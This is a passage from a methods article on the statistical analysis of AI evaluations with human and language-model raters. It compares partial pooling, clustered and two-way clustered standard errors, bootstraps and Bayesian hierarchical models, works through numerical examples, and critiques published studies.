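People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and partial pooling used those results to move the estimated effect on the core tasks from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Pooling removed most of the low end of the interval and barely changed the high end. A serious hindrance from language models therefore now fits the data poorly, but a doubling of the success rate remains possible. The probability of some benefit is 78 percent for the core tasks and 86 percent for a new task.

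Neither figure establishes a benefit, and the researchers describe the hierarchical analysis as post hoc. It also assumes that language models help to a similar degree with different tasks. The transcripts give some reason to doubt this, since people got usable instructions for one task but often received wrong sequences and materials for another. The prediction for a new task is the least secure result, because five tasks provide little evidence about how much the benefit varies between tasks. With so few groups, the prior can also noticeably affect the upper limit of 2.62, which the researchers present as an approximate ceiling on the average benefit. However, all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although they differed on individual tasks.

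The researchers also recorded how far each person got in four of the tasks. A separate ordered logit model for each task gave probabilities between 81 and 96 percent that language models helped people get further. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

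## When is a simpler analysis good enough?

A simpler analysis is usually good enough if it accounts for every grouping factor that matters and each factor has plenty of groups. In the worked example, two-way clustering gives almost the same result as the full hierarchical model, without priors or sampling. The hierarchical model is more useful when there are few raters, when nearly all the ratings are the same, or when the question is about the raters themselves.

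### Averaging by participant or by rater

The easiest method is to reduce each participant's nine scores to one average and run a t-test on the 20 averages. Each average covers three pairs and nine raters, so its variance is

0.20 + 0.30/3 + 0.30/9 + 1.20/9 = 0.467

Dividing by 20 gives 0.0233, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.153. With 20 averages, a t-test multiplies the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.67. This interval excludes zero, although the full model's interval includes it.

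Averaging by rater works better here because raters' tastes are the largest source of uncertainty. Each rater's average has a variance of 0.30 + 1.70/15 = 0.413, and dividing by 12 gives a standard error of 0.186. With a multiplier of 2.20 for 12 averages, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.76. This is close to the full model's interval, partly by luck, because the larger multiplier offsets most of the variation between participants that this analysis leaves out.

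A t-test assumes that the participants' averages are independent, which is true if each participant is the only person who rates their conversations. It isn't true in the worked example, where two participants usually share several raters. When the averages are independent, the only other assumption is that they are roughly bell-shaped, and the test works even with few people. For the ten students in *Clarify User Expertise*, it would use ten averages and a multiplier of 2.26. The analyst also doesn't have to choose random effects, so can't leave out a random slope by mistake.

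Averaging each participant's ratings gives every participant equal weight. That is reasonable if the question is about people, but it means someone who held one conversation counts as much as someone who held ten.

### Clustered standard errors

A *clustered standard error* leaves the overall mean as it is and corrects its variance afterwards. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic researcher recommends it for language-model tests whose questions come in groups. The formula is

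clustered variance = naive variance + (1/n²) × Σ (score − mean) × (other score − mean)

where the sum covers every score combined with every other score in its group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the variance rises. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive variance remains.

When the worked example is clustered by rater, each score has 14 partners and the average product is 0.30. The correction is 14 × 0.30/180 = 0.0233, so the total is 0.0111 + 0.0233 = 0.0344, the same as when averaging by rater. The two methods agree when all groups are the same size. When sizes differ, clustering still gives every score equal weight.

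Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in ten languages. The last column below is a rough estimate from Miller's figures, assuming all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by naive error | Implied intraclass correlation |
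|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The models are old, but the comparison shows how much the correction varies. The naive analysis was nearly good enough on RACE-H but overstated the precision by a factor of three on DROP. An evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies, but calculating both standard errors takes only a few lines of code.

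These benchmarks have hundreds of groups, while human evaluations often have a dozen raters. The clustered formula estimates the variation between groups from the groups themselves, so it is less accurate when there are few. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe this "few clusters" problem, in which intervals contain the true value less often than stated. They add that the problem can occur even with many groups.

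*Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) argues that analysts should cluster only by groups that they sampled, or to which they assigned treatments as a block. It justifies two-way clustering when sampling or assignment happened along two dimensions. An evaluation that draws both participants and raters from larger populations meets this condition. An analyst who treats the raters as fixed needs to cluster only by participant.

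### Two groupings at once

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, extended the method to groups that cross. The analyst clusters by participant, then by rater, then by each combination of the two, and calculates

variance = participant variance + rater variance − combination variance

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both include the variance that each score has on its own. In the worked example, no rater sees the same participant twice, so each combination contains a single score and the last term is just the naive variance:

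0.0233 + 0.0344 − 0.0111 = 0.0467

The square root is 0.216, the correct standard error. Clark's min F′ leaves out this subtraction.

The formula needs no term for conversation pairs, because each pair belongs to one participant and clustering by participant already allows for any kind of correlation among that person's scores. A third crossed factor, such as scenarios that many participants share, needs its own terms. Cameron and colleagues give a three-factor version that combines seven one-way calculations.

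In practice the formula's answer comes out slightly low, because the analyst measures each score's distance from the sample mean, which the same participants and raters have already pulled towards their own scores. Averaged over many studies like the worked example, the formula would give a variance of 0.0407 and a standard error of 0.202. A 95% interval using the usual multiplier of 1.96 would then contain the true preference about 91% of the time. To bring this back to about 95%, the analyst can multiply each one-way variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups, and replace 1.96 with 2.20, the multiplier for 12 groups.

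With three raters who each judge all 60 pairs, the correct standard error is 0.349. The unadjusted formula would give about 0.278, and its intervals would contain the true preference only about three-quarters of the time. The adjustments again restore the coverage, but the multiplier for three groups is 4.30, so the interval extends about 1.45 points to either side on a scale from −3 to +3, which is usually too wide to be useful.

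The formula can even produce a negative variance, because it subtracts one estimate from two others. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) notes that numerical problems tend to arise when groups are few, small or unbalanced, which is when analysts most need the correction. The paper instead proposes a permutation test, which compares the observed result with results from reshuffled data. The test assumes that swapping the labels of participants, or of raters, would not change the pattern of errors.

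For larger studies, the theory is reassuring. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) proves that, in large samples, the method works even when groups differ in kind, and clustering on an unnecessary factor does no harm. However, the mean of two-way data may not follow a bell curve. For example, if each score were a participant's quality multiplied by a rater's quality, both averaging zero, and every rater judged every participant, the overall mean would be the product of two averages, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. Chiang and Sasaki (2023) proved in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* that the mean does follow a bell curve under mild conditions, which they believe hold for most of the thousands of papers that have used the method.

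### Resampling people

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the old one and recalculating the result each time. Drawing individual scores from the worked example would give about 0.105 again, because it treats the scores as independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library with a bootstrap that draws whole groups of scores instead. This accounts for only one grouping factor, so drawing participants would still miss the variation between raters.

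The *pigeonhole bootstrap* draws participants and raters separately. If it draws participant 5 twice and rater 7 three times, the score that rater 7 gave participant 5's conversation appears six times. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method gives valid results in large samples. In the worked example, its standard error of about 0.24 is too large, because repeating the same score several times exaggerates the residual noise.

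When groups are few or very unequal, economists often use the *wild cluster bootstrap*. Its usual form keeps every group but reverses the sign of all residuals in randomly chosen groups. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* describes it as a better-performing method for linear models in such cases. But with three groups there are only eight possible sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.25.

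A bootstrap adds little for a simple mean, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimated quantity is complicated. A bootstrap is more useful for a ranking or a median, which have no convenient formula for the standard error.

The next table compares the methods on the worked example. The coverage figures are approximate and, except in the first row, account for the need to estimate the standard error from the data.

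| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores treated as independent | 0.105 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 66% |
| Average by participant, t-test | 0.153 | 0.03 to 0.67 | 83% |
| Average by rater, t-test | 0.186 | −0.06 to 0.76 | 91% |
| Two-way clustering, unadjusted | 0.202 | −0.05 to 0.75 | 91% |
| Two-way clustering, adjusted | 0.211 | −0.11 to 0.81 | 95% |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 0.24 | −0.13 to 0.83 | 96% |

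### Marginal models and mixed models without priors

A *marginal model* describes how the average answer differs between systems, without giving each participant or rater a term. It is usually fitted with generalised estimating equations. The analyst guesses how strongly answers in a group resemble one another, uses the guess to weight the data, and calculates clustered standard errors. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate the standard errors, provided there are many groups. In the worked example all groups are the same size, so the weighting would change little and the standard errors would match those from averaging. Standard software usually handles only one grouping factor. For two, an analyst can fit an ordinary logistic or probit regression to yes-or-no answers and use the two-way clustered errors of Cameron and colleagues, which cover both models.

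Marginal and hierarchical models can give different estimates when raters choose between systems. In the earlier probit example, a marginal model would directly estimate the 64 percent for raters as a whole, not the 69 percent for a rater with average taste. A developer needs the 64 percent figure to predict how many people will prefer A. A hierarchical model can also provide it, but the analyst has to average over the raters.

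Marginal models handle dropout poorly. If participants who dislike A in their first pair tend to leave, the remaining scores will favour A. An ordinary marginal model cannot correct for this, but a well-specified mixed model can, by using the early scores of those who left.

A non-Bayesian mixed model uses the same equation as the hierarchical model but estimates a single best value for each variance. In the worked example, its standard error would usually be close to 0.216. With a small-sample adjustment for the 12 raters, its interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.81, the same as the approximate Bayesian interval that allows for uncertain variances. So with 12 raters and mid-scale scores, including a term for raters matters far more than adding priors.

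Priors matter more when there are only three or four raters, or when almost every answer is the same. A weak prior then prevents the variance estimates of zero and absurd coefficients described earlier.

### Do Bayesian intervals have better coverage?

Most standard intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on small sets of right-or-wrong questions. They drew 100 values for a language model's true accuracy and, for each value, simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions (80,000 datasets in total). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

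Even when the questions were independent, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller datasets. When every answer is the same, the formula gives an interval of zero width because the estimated variance is zero. If raters in a safety evaluation flagged none of 20 independent conversations, the standard interval would run from 0% to 0%, while a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior would run from about 0.1% to 16%.

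For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues simulated a different accuracy for each group:

group accuracy ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the overall accuracy, and the Beta distribution produces values between 0 and 1. The groups' accuracies are all close to θ when d is large and differ widely when d is small. Clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage in small datasets. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups had the right coverage at every dataset size, and it took at most a fifth of a second.

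The simulation favoured the Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues fitted the model they had used to create the data, with the same priors, which guarantees the right coverage on average. The groups also differed from one another more than raters usually do. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d), and under the distribution they chose for d, the correlation is above 0.59 half the time, compared with 0.15 for raters in the worked example. The clustered intervals used the basic formula, and the small-sample adjustments described above would probably have improved them.

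Bowyer and colleagues checked what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept the uniform prior on θ but simulated language models with accuracies concentrated around 50, 83 or 17 percent. They also fixed the accuracy at 50, 80 or 95 percent and simulated 3,000 datasets for each. The clustered Bayesian intervals stayed close to nominal coverage in every case. But these checks changed only the overall accuracy. They still drew the spread between groups from the distribution the prior assumed, and the prior on that spread matters most when there are few groups.

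The study is therefore good evidence against the basic formulas for small sets of yes-or-no answers. It is less informative about human ratings on a seven-point scale, where scores are rarely all the same, and it doesn't cover designs that cross participants with raters, because every simulation has at most one grouping factor.

### Testing the case for HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues argue more broadly for hierarchical models in AI evaluation in their paper on HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. Their three examples use language models that have since been superseded. The tests are all scored automatically, so there are no human raters.

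In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. In another, the researchers compared it with GPT-4o on four coding and reasoning benchmarks. They plotted the hierarchical model's 95% intervals beside ordinary standard errors and concluded that the standard errors were too narrow and could lead to overconfidence.

This comparison doesn't support the conclusion. An error bar of one standard error on each side is about half as wide as a 95% interval from the same analysis. The table below replaces the standard errors with ordinary 95% intervals, calculated from the scores and the number of questions.

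| Language model and test | Questions | Hierarchical 95% interval | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 1,257 | 44–49% | 44–50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 6,768 | 83–85% | 83–85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 34–40% | 34–40% |
| GPT-4o, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 47–53% | 47–53% |

The intervals are practically identical. With a thousand or more questions per test, partial pooling adds almost nothing. Luettgau and colleagues attribute their wider intervals to shrinkage, but shrinkage usually makes the interval for an individual group narrower. Their t-tests and hierarchical analysis also showed the same differences between the two language models.

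The hierarchical intervals may themselves be slightly too narrow, because the model has no term for the passages that questions share in RACE-H, one of the four benchmarks. Judging by Miller's ratio of 1.10, this omission would make the interval about a tenth too narrow.

The two approaches differ more on overall accuracy. Pooling all the questions gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78 percent, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the scores for the two fields, as is a simple average of those scores, at about 65 percent. The analyst therefore mainly has to decide whether the fields should count equally.

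Under the HiBayES rule, two systems are equivalent if one system's interval lies inside the other's. This conclusion can be badly wrong when one system has little data. Suppose system B answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, with an interval from 67 to 73 percent, and system A answers 5 of 10, with an interval from 23 to 77 percent. B's interval lies inside A's, so the two would count as equivalent, yet the probability that A is at least five percentage points worse is about 85 percent.

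The third example is stronger evidence for the method. Four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, up to ten times each at different levels of reasoning effort. They tended to pass or fail every attempt at a given task, so ten attempts provided little more information than one. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success predicted the data better than one that did not. By its estimates, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

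A t-test can't easily handle language model, difficulty, effort and task together. But an analyst who only wanted to compare two language models could average each model's attempts at each task and analyse the 165 differences.

### Clustering by participant in a recent study

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used clustered errors for an experiment with 968 people. Each participant had three conversations with a language model that played someone in distress. Between conversations, some received advice from an AI coach, some watched short videos, some did both and the rest did neither. The coach raised overall empathy scores by 0.98 standard deviations.

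Clustering by participant is a sound choice with 968 participants and only three conversations each, and a hierarchical model would probably have changed little. But a language model scored all the conversations, so the analysis effectively has one rater, and adjusting for participants can't show whether people would agree with its scores.

In a follow-up to test this, 150 human raters each compared ten pairs of conversations from a pool of 150 and chose the more empathic conversation in each pair. Each extra point in a conversation's score from the language model multiplied the odds that a rater would choose it by 1.155, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.20 when clustered by rater.

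During data collection, 34 people accidentally received the same sequence of comparisons. The main analysis kept one of them at random. An alternative analysis included all 183 raters and clustered them by sequence instead, so that those 34 people formed one group:

| Analysis | Raters | Groups | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, clustered by rater | 150 | 150 | 1.155 | 1.11 to 1.20 |
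| Alternative, clustered by sequence | 183 | 150 | 1.157 | 1.14 to 1.18 |

The estimate barely changed but the interval became less than half as wide, so Kumar and colleagues' description of the results as substantively identical fits only the estimate. Adding 33 independent raters would normally narrow the interval by only about a tenth, and these 33 all judged comparisons that were already in the data. Clustered standard errors can be unreliable when one group is much larger than the others, and here one group had 340 choices and the others had ten each. The original, wider interval is therefore safer to use.

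Neither analysis clusters by conversation, although each conversation appeared in 20 of the 1,500 choices on average. If people particularly liked one conversation for reasons the language model missed, that would affect many choices. The association would probably remain statistically significant even after accounting for this, because the estimate is about eight standard errors from zero. Its true variance would have to be about 17 times larger than calculated to change that.

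### Choosing an analysis

A simple analysis is easier to explain, check and repeat, and it always produces an answer. A hierarchical model takes longer to set up, may fail to converge, and needs priors that readers can dispute. But it also gives estimates for individual raters, and its results account for uncertainty about how much raters differ.

It is often worth running both a mixed model and an analysis with two-way clustering. Suppose raters score the systems separately and an analyst fits a mixed model with random intercepts but no random slopes. In the worked example, the model's standard error for the difference between A and B would be just under 0.10. Two-way clustering of the differences would give about 0.21, and the gap would alert the analyst to the missing slopes.

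The numbers of groups in this table are rough guides.

| Design | Suitable analysis | Effort and possible trouble | Priors | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants rate their own conversations, in similar numbers | Average by participant, then a t-test | Minutes; no convergence trouble | None | Very easy |
| One grouping factor with 50 or more groups of unequal size | Clustered standard errors, or a marginal model for yes-or-no answers | Low; unreliable if one group dominates | None | Easy |
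| Participants crossed with raters, 30 or more of each | Two-way clustered errors | Low; the variance is occasionally negative | None | Fairly easy |
| Participants crossed with 10 to 30 raters, few scores at the ends of the scale | Mixed model with a small-sample adjustment, or adjusted two-way clustering | Moderate; the mixed model may not converge | None | Moderate |
| Five to ten raters, very rare answers, or questions about how raters differ | Bayesian hierarchical model | High; needs checks on the sampling | Needed, and can affect the result | Harder, though the probabilities are easy to read |
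| Three or four raters | Each rater's result separately, with claims limited to those raters | Low | None | Easy |

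## When does a hierarchical model still overstate certainty?

A hierarchical model estimates uncertainty from the differences between participants, between raters and between conversations. Anything that affects all of them alike does not widen the interval, even if it changes the result greatly. The interval can therefore be too narrow even when the model has every term the design allows and the study has many raters.

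### A bias that all raters share

Suppose every rater in the worked example gives extra credit for length, system A writes longer answers, and this adds 0.2 to every score:

score = (β + 0.2) + participant's tendency + pair's own lean + rater's taste + residual

The 0.2 is in all 180 scores, so comparing the scores with one another can't reveal it. The model estimates β + 0.2 instead of β, and the four variances stay the same. A larger study makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

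| Participants, pairs and raters | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 0.216 | 85% |
| Four times as many of each | 0.108 | 54% |
| Ten times as many of each | 0.068 | 17% |

Whether the 0.2 is an error depends on the claim. Raters' liking for long answers belongs in the estimate if a developer wants to know which system people prefer, but it is a bias if the developer wants to know which system gives better medical advice. To detect that bias, an evaluator needs information from outside the ratings, such as how patients fared, or an experiment that changes the suspected cause. For example, raters could judge versions of the answers cut to the same length.

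### One pool of raters, one set of scenarios

Raters from one source may share a taste that other people lack. If all 12 raters work at one hospital, any shared taste affects every score, just as the 0.2 did. Suppose the variance of these shared tastes between hospitals is 0.09. For a claim about clinicians in general, the variance of the mean is then 0.0467 + 0.09 = 0.1367, so the standard error is 0.370 and the 95% interval runs from −0.37 to 1.07. The model would still report a standard error of 0.216, because ratings from one hospital contain no information about differences between hospitals. With three raters from each of four hospitals, the standard error would be about 0.263, and the analyst would have some evidence of how much hospitals differ.

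The same applies to scenarios. Suppose the preference for A varies between scenarios with a variance of 0.20. If everyone in the study acts out the same scenario, the standard error for a claim about scenarios in general is 0.497. With three scenarios, it is 0.337. A study also usually uses only one version of its instructions, system prompt and chat window. A chat window that makes long answers hard to read would lower the ratings of whichever system writes them, in every conversation.

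Brain-imaging studies have this problem with pictures and sounds, as the earlier psychology experiments did with words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed existing experiments with stimuli as a random effect and found much smaller standardised effects than the usual analysis gives, probably because the experiments used so few stimuli. If everyone sees the stimuli in the same order, the analyst also can't separate the effect of a stimulus from the effect of its position. Evaluators can avoid this by varying the order of their scenarios.

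### Yarkoni's argument and the replies

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that most of psychology makes this mistake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers intend their claims to hold for other people, and also for other stimuli, tasks and research sites.
2. A statistical result supports generalising over one of these only if the model treats it as a source of random variation.
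3. Psychologists routinely do this for people but seldom for anything else.
4. Their results therefore support much narrower claims than the ones they write down, and the false positive rate for the broader claims can be far above the stated one.

Yarkoni concludes that this mismatch between words and statistics underlies many of psychology's problems, including findings that fail to replicate. By the same argument, "people prefer system A" would be too broad a conclusion from the worked example if the study used one interface and a few tasks.

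*Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology* describes the same worry in an earlier crisis in social psychology, when Epstein doubted that even replicable results would hold after minor changes in the stimuli. Gergen went further and argued that psychological findings don't stay stable over time, a view Schlenker considered too pessimistic.

The journal published 38 commentaries on Yarkoni's article, and some commentators doubted that random effects would solve the problem. One difficulty is that a random effect treats the scenarios in a study as a random sample from some population, but evaluators usually write the scenarios themselves. A model with a random effect for 49 scenarios written by one team can estimate how much results vary among scenarios that team would write, but results may vary much more among real users' conversations.

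Other commentators denied there is a crisis. A broad claim can be a conjecture that later studies test in new settings, in which case no single study has to establish it. One critic accepted nearly all of Yarkoni's practical proposals and agreed that some research would benefit from more random factors, but didn't think the proposals followed from the argument about generalisation.

Even if both objections are correct, the interval still excludes the missing variance. Waiting for later studies is reasonable in basic research, but it helps less when a developer has to choose a system now. The developer can vary the scenarios and the source of raters within the study, and limit the claim to the factors the study varied.

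### Is disagreement between raters noise?

A hierarchical model treats each rater's taste as a random departure from an average, but raters may disagree because they hold different views of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers by four language models to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scale and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

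| Quality | ICC, one rating | ICC, average of three ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The ICC here is for ratings of the same answer. For a single rating, it was below 0.40 for all eight qualities, which is poor by a common convention. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement about each answer with the disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

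The raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system. Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 3.82, while rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, others scored low, but a constant gap between raters is enough to produce it. If three raters each gave every answer one fixed score, and the three scores differed, alpha would be about −0.5 even though no score depended on the answer. Rater C gave a 2 to 96 percent of the answers that rater A had scored 4, hardly more than rater C's 92 percent across all answers.

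The gap therefore reflects different standards, which interviews after the ratings helped explain. Rater C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, Jafari and colleagues describe rater A as putting safety first, rater B as asking whether an answer would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and rater C as most concerned with cultural context. All three are recognised approaches to psychiatry, so more training with the scale would probably not have removed the differences.

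The study is better evidence that such differences exist than of how common they are. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so another who puts safety first might not score like rater A. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how consistent each one was. The paper also infers from rater C's scores, the highest on the two harm scales, that this rater saw the most potential harm, but elsewhere it describes 5 as the best score on every scale. If 5 meant least harm, rater C found the answers safer than the other raters did.

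The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on the most dangerous topics. Their ratings were 0.60 points from the average for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. Disagreement also varied by language model. On boundaries, it was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4. These figures would have been about equal if the psychiatrists had differed only in overall strictness, which cancels in a comparison. Some of the disagreement therefore probably affects the comparison.

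### What the average means when raters differ in principle

The average of rater A's and rater C's scores for boundaries is 2.97, although rater C almost always gave a 2. If the two raters are typical, this average estimates the average score psychiatrists would give, but it matches neither rater's standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice.

In the worked example, the rater variance of 0.30 could also come from two groups of raters who disagree. Suppose half of all raters have an average preference of 0.90 and the other half −0.20. The overall mean is still 0.35 and the standard deviation between raters is still 0.55, so the model would give the same interval as before. But half of all raters would lean towards B, instead of the 26 percent calculated earlier for a bell curve.

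An evaluator should report groups separately when they favour different systems, or when the people using the result care about one group in particular. A crisis line with a safety-first policy has little use for an average over all three psychiatrists. Ideally, the evaluator defines the groups before seeing the ratings and recruits several raters for each. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking raters to state their approach before they start, checking agreement on each quality before deciding whether to average it, and sending answers with strong disagreement for further human review. An analyst who finds groups only by sorting raters by their scores will always see differences between them, and so needs to confirm the groups with new ratings.

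### Language models as raters

Evaluators increasingly use language models as raters because they can score thousands of conversations cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that these raters' errors do not appear to be random noise. Some raters give higher scores to models from their own family, to longer answers or to particular styles.

As with a human rater, asking one language model for more judgments leaves its taste unchanged. Suppose language models' tastes vary as much as human raters' do in the worked example, and one language model judges each of the 60 pairs three times. The variance of the mean is

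0.20/20 + 0.30/60 + 0.30/1 + 1.20/180 = 0.3217

The standard error is 0.567. Data from one language model can't be used to estimate how much language models differ, so an analyst who treats the 180 judgments as coming from different raters might report 0.147 instead. The 0.567 figure also depends on the repeated judgments having independent residuals. If the language model gives nearly the same answer each time, the repetition adds even less information.

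Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian framework for measuring the biases of language-model graders during an evaluation. Their basic model is an ordered logit in which a score depends on who graded the answer and which language model wrote it. They demonstrate it on simulated data about a fictional researcher who wants to hand over her grading to a language model:

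- When the researcher and the language model grade the same 100 answers, the language model is stricter, and the credible interval for the difference excludes zero.
- With graders from two model families, a term for each combination of grader and author suggests that the graders favour their own family. The intervals partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues call for more data.
- With three human and three language-model graders, a hierarchical version estimates an average and a spread for each type of grader. The humans are more generous on average.
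- In side-by-side choices, a term for the difference in length shows a preference for longer answers, especially in the language-model grader.

They also use the fitted model to simulate new scores and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each simulation, which gives a range of values instead of one number. Alpha starts below zero but rises substantially after they remove each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement in this example came from some graders being consistently stricter than others.

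Simulated examples show how to recover known biases, but not how large real graders' biases are. The length term needs careful interpretation with real data, because longer answers may be better. The simpler models have no term for the individual answer, so they treat two grades of the same answer as independent. Because the framework uses human scores as the reference, it can't detect a bias that humans and language models share.

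*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) measured differences between real language-model raters. Eleven open models used interview transcripts to estimate how 189 people had answered a depression questionnaire. Lin also varied the wording of the request, the answer format, the part of the transcript and the scoring rule, giving 880 combinations in total. In the main variance analysis, which used 330 of these combinations, the choice of language model accounted for 30.0 percent of the variance in scores, and stable differences between the people accounted for 10.5 percent.

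Lin summarises the components with two coefficients from *generalisability theory*, a branch of measurement research that separates differences between people from differences due to how someone measures them:

generalisability = person variance / (person variance + relative error)

dependability = person variance / (person variance + absolute error)

Relative error includes only rater differences that vary from person to person. Absolute error also includes differences that raise or lower everyone's scores. If one language model scores everybody five points too high, dependability falls but generalisability doesn't change, because the model still puts people in the right order. Generalisability is therefore the relevant measure for ranking people, while deciding who passes a fixed threshold depends on dependability.

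For a single combination, the person variance is 2.44, the relative error is 4.83 and the absolute error is 20.68, which gives a generalisability of about 0.34 and a dependability of about 0.11. The next table shows how averaging improves both. Every row also averages over two versions of the transcript, one with only the interviewee's words and one with the whole conversation.

| Ratings averaged | Generalisability | Dependability |
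|---|---|---|
| One language model, one wording, one format | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| One language model, five wordings, three formats | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Eleven language models, one wording, one format | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Eleven language models, five wordings, three formats | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Asking one language model in 15 different ways improved the ratings much less than asking 11 language models once each. Varying only the prompt is similar to asking the same person again in different words.

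Even different language models are not fully independent raters. Lin compared reasonably accurate raters by having each select as many people as the questionnaire had flagged as likely to be depressed. Two raters disagreed on 18 percent of people on average, while a rater and the questionnaire disagreed on 24 percent. If the raters' errors had been independent, two raters would have disagreed on roughly a third of people. So the raters tended to differ from the questionnaire on the same people. Some of these differences may come from faults in the questionnaire, which people filled in themselves, or from symptoms that never came up in the interview. Even so, agreement between the language models would have been a poor guide to their accuracy.

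The language models in this study rated people instead of AI systems. They were also small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models. A second set of 86 interviews gave similar results. The choice of language model accounted for 26.2 percent of the variance, and the person accounted for 13.0 percent.

### Choices made after seeing the data

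An interval also assumes that the analyst would have used the same analysis whatever the data looked like. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists choices that researchers often make during a study, including whom to exclude, which variables to adjust for, how to transform the scores and when to stop collecting data. Hierarchical models add the choice of random effects, and Bayesian models add the choice of priors.

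Excluding one rater could change the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose the rater least favourable to A has an average of −0.65, which is about what one would expect for the lowest of 12. If an analyst decides that this rater was careless and drops their 15 scores, the mean rises from 0.35 to 0.44 and the estimated variance between raters falls from 0.30 to about 0.23. The 95% interval now runs from 0.03 to 0.85 and excludes zero. The rater may have been careless, but readers can't tell whether the analyst would have looked for carelessness in a rater who strongly favoured A.

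*Preregistration* limits this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, exclusions and analysis before they see the results. Lin did so and finalized the code before comparing the ratings with the questionnaire. One prediction was that language models reading only the interviewer's words would still distinguish depressed people from others, with an accuracy score above 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. This seemed correct until Lin found that two faulty output files had caused the software to leave out one of the 11 language models. With that model restored, the score was 0.59. The prediction had failed, which could have gone unnoticed if Lin had not set an exact threshold in advance.

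A plan can also commit a study to a poor comparison in advance. Lin tested a rule that chooses a prompt for each language model based on how well the model's ratings agree when the request is reworded. Before analysing the second set of interviews, Lin predicted that the chosen prompt would beat the model's median prompt for at least nine of the 11 models. It did so for exactly nine. But the median included prompts with a cruder scoring rule, and the chosen prompt beat a sensible fixed prompt for only five models. Lin reported both comparisons and labelled the one with the fixed prompt as exploratory.

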